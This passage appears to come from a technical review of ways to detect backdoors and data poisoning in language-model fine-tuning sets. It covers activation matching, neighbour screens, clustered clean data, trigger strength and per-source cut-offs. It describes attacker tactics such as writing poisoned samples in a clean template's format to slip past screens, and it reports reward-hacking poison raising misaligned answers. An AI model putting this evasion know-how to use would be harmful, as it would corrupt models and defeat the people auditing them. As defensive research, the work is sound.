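The method needs the model's weights and one backward pass per sample. Each pass takes 20 to 50 milliseconds, so 100,000 samples take roughly 35 to 85 minutes. The model does not need to have already learned the backdoor. The choice of layer is important. In a test on one dataset, the final layer gave a precision above 99%, while the best middle layer with the automatic cut-off flagged nearly everything.

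### Searching near the trigger

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does not depend on the wording or length of the response. The defender trains a presumed-clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measures how far the two still differ on other prompts. With $h_\ell$ for the activation at layer ℓ on the last token of the prompt, the score is

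$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{matched}(x),\, h_\ell^{suspect}(x)\big)\Big)$$

If the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, the matched model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. The two should then agree on most prompts and differ when the trigger appears.

They also differ on prompts that are close to the trigger. The researchers trained a backdoor that activates when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, then scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it, though neither kind of prompt activates the backdoor. A defender who read the highest-scoring groups could guess the trigger by combining Harry Potter with obsession.

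The next table gives scores for several backdoors, measured in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The near misses resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor.

| Trigger | Exact trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Fixed deployment string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
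| Memorised suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Memorised suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 |

A broad set of prompts is likely to include neighbours of a trigger that has a meaning. An arbitrary string has no such neighbours, so the researchers do not expect the method to find it from ordinary prompts alone. The table shows that strings still score very high when they are present. A defender screening fine-tuning data already has the poisoned requests and could score each one directly, which would make this weakness matter much less. The researchers did not test this. Their scores are also averages over groups of prompts, and the score of a single request would be noisier.

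An attacker who controls the training can try to make a backdoored model's activations resemble clean ones. In a test on the Harry Potter backdoor, though, the setting that hid the backdoor best also cut its success rate on triggered prompts to 13%.

The method takes more compute than the others because the defender must fine-tune one model on the suspect data and a clean model to match it. The result also depends on the choice of clean model, since two models with different training may differ on sensitive requests for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. None of the tests used a pure writing style as the trigger, and the closest trigger tested, severe emotional distress, had one of the lowest scores.

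The 10,000 ordinary prompts must also be free of the trigger. This is easy if the trigger is an odd string or a narrow topic. But if it is a common habit such as polite phrasing, hundreds of those prompts may contain it, and the matched model will also learn to reproduce the backdoor's activations.

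## Clean data that is itself clustered

A group of harmless samples may share rare features that other samples on the same topics lack. A neighbour screen then gives these clean samples much the same scores as poisoned ones.

### Why fine-tuning data is uneven

Developers often build a fine-tuning set by merging smaller datasets, each made to teach one behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, released all its training data. Only 220 of the 940,000 fine-tuning prompts teach the model who made it. One maths dataset supplies 6.8% of the total, and 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. Over 100,000 samples pair a two-part maths problem with the same closing phrase.

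Near-duplicates appear when developers expand a small dataset. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues had only 208 archaic bird names, so they paired each name with several paraphrases of the same request. Specialist tasks can also make up a tiny share of the data. *Watch the Weights* examined 3,000 examples from the training data of OLMo, another open model, and found that about 0.1% concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

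Requests in minority languages are a problem because their features overlap little with those of their neighbours, however the defender chooses the neighbours. Suppose 20 of 10,000 requests are in Malay. A multilingual embedding will match a Malay question about planets with English questions about planets, which lack the features for Malay. An embedding that mainly reflects language will match it with the other Malay requests, which may be about unrelated subjects.

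### Harmless groups flagged, poison hidden

Suppose 300 clean samples in the constructed example come from one template, spread over many topics. The template adds ten features to each of them, and no other sample has these features. Their rarity weight is ln(10,000/300), or 3.51, so the weighted overlap between a template sample and its topic neighbours is

$$\frac{30 \times 1.61}{50 \times 1.61 + 10 \times 3.51} = \frac{48.3}{115.6} = 0.42$$

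| Group | Samples | Overlap with topic neighbours | Overlap within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other clean samples | 9,650 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Clean template | 300 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Poisoned | 50 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

A cut-off of 0.45 flags all 300 template samples along with the 50 poisoned ones, so its precision is 14%. Searching for unusually high overlaps has the same problem, because template samples overlap almost as much as poisoned ones. A template with only 50 samples would have the same scores as the attack.

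Lowering the cut-off to 0.39 appears to separate the groups only because the table leaves out the variation within them. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, that cut-off flags about 32 poisoned samples, 109 template samples and 42 others, and precision rises only to 18%.

Deleting the 300 template samples would remove only 3% of the clean data, but those samples might be the model's only training data for one task. Random false alarms do less damage because they are spread across all the tasks.

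A template can also hide poison. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that attackers can craft poisoned samples to mimic the activations of clean ones. Suppose an attacker writes the 50 poisoned samples in the template's format, so that 350 samples now share the template features, whose weight falls to 3.35. If the embedding responds to format as well as topic, a poisoned sample's neighbours will mostly be clean template samples. This is a realistic risk, because Murray and colleagues found it hard to separate meaning from syntax when they embedded complete requests. On the same topic, the poisoned sample's overlap with these neighbours is

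$$\frac{30 \times 1.61 + 10 \times 3.35}{50 \times 1.61 + 10 \times 3.35 + 10 \times 5.30} = \frac{81.8}{167.0} = 0.49$$

All 50 poisoned samples pass the cut-off of 0.45 because the shared template features offset the trigger's effect on their scores. Their scores are still far below the 0.72 of their clean neighbours, but a single cut-off for the whole dataset doesn't account for that difference.

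### A trigger can be a natural feature

Better scoring alone may not distinguish an attack from a clean cluster. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

Pasting hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, without changing the labels made a model trained on the images more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. Every poisoned image was a plausible photograph of a cat in a hat, and a collection nobody had tampered with might contain the same images. An attacker may not need to change the data. Adding a small picture of a tennis ball to a picture of a fish could make a model trained on the original ImageNet classify the fish as a tennis ball.

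Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on an assumption that an attack can break. A neighbour screen relies on poisoned samples occupying unusual positions among the model's activations, so an attacker who knows this can try to make them blend in.

The argument is strongest when each poisoned sample is harmless on its own, such as a photo of a cat in a hat. But a response that pastes user input into a database command is unsafe whoever wrote it, so a reviewer can object to it without proving an attack. The defender may also know which supplier sent each sample, information that the images in this argument do not include.

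### Whether the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger has a stronger effect on the model than any natural feature found in the same number of samples. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when exactly *k* training examples contain it. For a classifier, the output could be the margin by which the given label beats the others. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

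$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

If *p* training examples contain the trigger, and α is the share of the dataset used to train each test model, the assumption is

$$s_{trigger}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_{other}(\alpha p)$$

for some positive δ and every other feature present in *p* examples. The reasoning is that a successful attack must raise *g* from a low value to a high one, so *g* must rise steeply somewhere. If a natural feature were stronger, it would itself make a better backdoor.

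To estimate strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small image models for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then approximated each model's output as a sum of contributions from its training examples and searched for groups of examples that strongly supported one another. Removing the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of images stopped the attack in all eight tests. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, close to the accuracy on clean images. In the four dirty-label tests, activation clustering hardly changed accuracy on triggered images.

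The assumption failed at first in one of the eight tests. With 5% of the images poisoned, each random half contained about 1,235 poisoned images. The model had already learned the trigger so well that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% fixed this. A steep rise at some number of poisoned samples does not guarantee one at the number the defender tests.

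Language models could easily have the same problem. If 250 samples are poisoned, a random half contains about 125, which is more than the 50 to 90 from which GPT-3.5-turbo learned its backdoor. The defender would need smaller subsets, but the right size depends on how many samples are poisoned, which the defender doesn't know. Computing time is another obstacle. If one fine-tuning run took an hour, 100,000 runs would take over 11 years on one machine.

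The assumption also requires the trigger to be stronger than natural features of the same size. This may not hold, because some small, ordinary clusters in Tülu 3 had strong effects.

### Ordinary clusters that taught triggers

Murray and colleagues built one tool that searches for prompts that make a model behave inappropriately, and another that traces the behaviour back to the training data. In Tülu 3, they linked several odd behaviours to clusters of training data that nobody had planted as an attack.

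| Cluster in the training data | Unintended trigger | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 220 prompts about the model's identity | A question about who made an AI model | Credits Ai2 with other developers' models |
| About 250 questions about false inventions | "When did X invent Y?" | Denies true inventions |
| A coding dataset with 85% of all uses of "elucidate" | Formal vocabulary | Writes code nobody asked for |
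| A maths dataset with much of the LaTeX | LaTeX in a problem | Invents the output of software it cannot run |
| Over 100,000 two-part maths samples | Two numbered parts | Ends with "I hope it is correct" |

The researchers tested the link for inventions by training models with different mixtures of data. The original samples contained correct denials of false claims, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane, but the model also learned to deny true ones, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the samples reduced this error, as did adding correctly answered questions about true inventions. Later training stages sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened the behaviours the researchers tracked, but generally did not remove them.

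Like the 250 poisoned samples in the earlier example of a 100,000-sample dataset, the 250 invention questions pair a property of the request with a behaviour. Flagging them produces false positives and reduces precision if the defender is looking for an attacker, but it is correct if the defender is looking for behaviours that depend on the wrong property of the request.

Clustered clean data also calls for a different response from a planted backdoor, which usually has no useful behaviour to preserve. Deleting the 220 identity prompts would stop the model from crediting Ai2 with other developers' models, but the model might no longer identify its own developer correctly. Adding questions about other developers' models, with correct answers, would probably be better.

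A neighbour screen would not find all these clusters. A feature active only on the 220 identity prompts would have a rarity weight of ln(940,000/220), or 8.4. A feature for the two-part maths format, active on at least 100,000 samples, would have a weight of at most 2.2, and most of a sample's topic neighbours might share it. The screen would therefore probably flag the identity prompts and miss the maths format, although the model learned an unintended trigger from both.

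### When ordinary variation hides the trigger

Harmless differences between prompts can also hide a trigger. The case study in *Watch the Weights* used a model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The researchers took 313 harmful prompts and had another model write a harmless prompt with similar syntax for each. They recorded every layer's activations at the start of the response and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data varies most.

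The first two directions separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the data included all 313 harmful prompts with the trigger added, but not when it included only ten. Directions built from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as a request for cheerful words and one for curse words, separated harmful from harmless prompts but did not cleanly separate triggered from untriggered ones.

The variation that a property adds to the activations depends on how many prompts have it. If a share π of the prompts has a property that shifts activations by a distance *d*, the property adds π(1 − π)*d*² to the variation. Harmfulness divides the prompts almost in half, so it adds about 0.25*d*². A trigger in 10 of 636 prompts adds only about 0.015*d*² for the same shift, so it would have to shift activations about four times as far as harmfulness does to account for as much variation.

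This is stronger evidence against looking for the largest patterns in a dataset than against a neighbour screen. Ten triggered prompts can be close to one another even if they account for little of the total variation. But the screen would still need neighbours with similar levels of harmfulness, because differences in harmfulness could otherwise dominate the overlaps.

The main method in *Watch the Weights* derives directions from the change in the model's weights and flags prompts that fall outside the normal range. It caught 93% or more of triggered prompts in most tests but only 27% in one. The researchers suspect that the trigger words in that test, including "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations that set the normal range. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other words.

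They also tested a rival detector, BEAT, on varied conversations that included jailbreaks and instructional text. With the false positive rate set at 2%, it caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts across five models. BEAT's original evaluation used 100 short, ordinary prompts. A defender should therefore measure false positives on data as varied as the data to be screened.

### Clean data that makes poison effective

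Clusters of similar clean data also affect what the model learns. In the German experiment described earlier, 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers had no effect until Clarke and colleagues added similar clean lists. Extra training does not explain this, because the model still produced no German when trained on only the poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture. Clean data also strengthened kinds of poison other than subliminal learning, which is Anthropic's term for the transfer of a trait through unrelated data.

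In one test, the poisoned samples were requests for a bird's name from a user named Michael, each answered with a name no longer in use. After training on 600 of these, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's other questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other users. The researchers note that the language model that judged the answers was lenient.

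Another test used examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the stated measure of success instead of doing the task well. Each poisoned sample began with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. After training on these samples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when given that instruction, compared with 4.3% before this training. When 80% of the samples were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%.

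The clean data worked best when it resembled the poison. In the reward-hacking test, replacing it with general instructions reduced the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing it with maths problems, to 6.0%. In the German test, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the effect, but replacing only half did not. Removing the user names from every prompt also eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested.

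Clarke and colleagues express the role of similarity in a formula for *L*, the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data that matches the poisoned task. The constants *a* and *c* represent the pull towards the original model's behaviour on the task and the trigger. The researchers use illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With these values, *L* is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned samples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean samples raises it to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

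The formula cannot explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The language-model experiments also used only two small models, mostly with LoRA and a single trigger name.

Other attacks respond differently to clean data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack whose success depended on the poisoned share of the data. Mixing 2,000 poisoned samples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. The number of poisoned samples a defender can safely leave in the data therefore depends on the attack and on the rest of the dataset.

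### Judging samples alone or against their neighbours

Clarke and colleagues warn against evaluating data in isolation. They did not test screening samples by comparing them with their neighbours, so what follows is an inference from their results.

Comparing samples with their neighbours should have an advantage over judging them alone, because the clean data that helps the model learn the trigger should also help the defender detect it. That data consists of similar requests without the trigger, which a search for topic neighbours should return. In the bird test, a request from Michael would have neighbours from other users, and its response would differ from theirs by using an archaic name.

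This advantage disappears if the clean data contains similar clusters. In the largest German mixture, half of the 100,000 clean requests had no name, and the rest were divided among ten names, with about 5,000 requests each. Michael also appeared in 5,000 requests. A screen of the requests would find 11 clusters of about the same size, with nothing to mark one as poisoned. The responses would probably not reveal the difference either, since they were all lists of numbers.

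A clean result also applies only to the dataset that the defender screened. If a developer later adds similar clean data, the defender should screen the merged dataset again. If the model and SAE are the same, the defender can reuse the stored activation patterns and record only the new samples, but still has to recalculate all the weights, neighbours and scores.

### Removing duplicates and standardising templates

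Removing near-duplicates, which MinHash can find with little compute, shrinks some clean clusters before scoring. But samples from one template may contain different problems with different answers, so keeping only one of the 300 would discard useful training data. The defender can instead keep them all for training and score one representative of each near-identical group. Samples belong in the same group only if both their requests and their responses match. Otherwise, the defender could score a clean sample in place of a poisoned one with the same request.

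Thinning out the clean data does not defend against the backdoor itself. With the same illustrative values in the formula above, a defender would have to remove about 99% of the 100,000 matched clean samples to halve *L*.

Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a step before merging datasets: removing or standardising templates and tags that identify a sample's source. This would stop a source's format from acting as a trigger and would also remove the features that make a template look suspicious. It would not affect a trigger in the content of the request, and some formats carry information the model needs.

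### Correcting for local density

The local outlier factor, which compares a sample's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours, works well for poison hidden in a template. The poisoned samples in that example are 0.51 from their neighbours, which are 0.28 from one another, so their simplified factor is about 1.8, compared with 1 for ordinary samples.

The correction is less helpful when the screen has flagged a harmless template. With ten activation neighbours, each of the 300 template samples has only other template samples as neighbours and scores 1. The original 50 poisoned samples also have only one another as neighbours and score 1, so the correction clears both groups. Adjusting for topic leaves both flagged, because their topic neighbours have normal scores.

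Setting *k* between the sizes of the two groups can separate them. At *k* = 160, the template samples still score 1, while the poisoned samples, most of whose neighbours are now clean, score 1.42. This adds the assumption that the attack is smaller than the harmless clusters. At this setting, the method would mistake a specialist task with 40 samples for an attack and an attack with 500 samples for a template.

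### Separate cut-offs for each source

If the developer has recorded where each sample came from, the defender can set a separate cut-off for each source. Samples from a source filled by one template are then judged by what is normal for that template. The defender should also choose neighbours within the source. Suppose 50 poisoned samples use the template, scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the cut-off flags 0.1% of clean samples. Comparing the poisoned samples with other template samples would catch about 40% of them, while comparing them with topic neighbours outside the template would catch about 8%, because the template lowers the scores of clean and poisoned samples alike.

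Small sources make this harder. If 50 of a source's 100 samples are poisoned, a trigger feature that is rare in the whole dataset appears in half of that source's samples. Recalculating the rarity weights within the source would reduce the feature's weight from 5.30 to 0.69, and a poisoned sample's overlap with a clean one would be about 0.55 instead of 0.36. If the whole source is poisoned, no sample in it stands out. The defender should therefore keep the weights from the full dataset and also compare sources with one another.

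Trusted samples also become more expensive. At the 1,000 per cut-off calculated earlier, 20 sources would require 20,000, or about 670 hours of reading.

### Comparing responses within a cluster

The most direct way to distinguish a harmless template from an attack is to check whether the shared feature goes with a change in the responses. For a suspicious feature and a particular behaviour, the difference is

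$$D = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{feature}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{no feature, similar request})$$

In the database example, requests that mention 2024 always have unsafe responses and similar requests that don't mention it never do, so *D* is 1. For a template that changes only the layout of the request, *D* should be near zero for any behaviour. *D* therefore distinguishes a backdoor from a clean template better than looking for a tight cluster does. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), which looks for backdoors in systems that detect network intrusions, assumes that poisoned samples resemble one another in their trigger features and vary in the rest, but samples that share a clean template also resemble one another in the template's features and vary in the rest.

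The comparison requires a description of the behaviour. Murray and colleagues' tracing tool uses a language model to write ten short descriptions of every request and ten of every response, or two million for 100,000 samples. The tool then finds responses that resemble the unwanted behaviour and counts the properties their requests share. A defender could avoid most of this work by describing only the flagged clusters and their closest unflagged neighbours.

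A large *D* does not prove an attack. In Tülu 3's data, 93% of the two-part maths problems have responses with the phrase "I hope it is correct", so the phrase would stand out if similar problems lacked it. A person still has to decide whether the behaviour is harmful, accidental or intended.

A small *D* does not rule out an attack either. In a clean-label attack, like those Zeng and colleagues tested, similar requests without the trigger would have the same response, so *D* would be close to zero.
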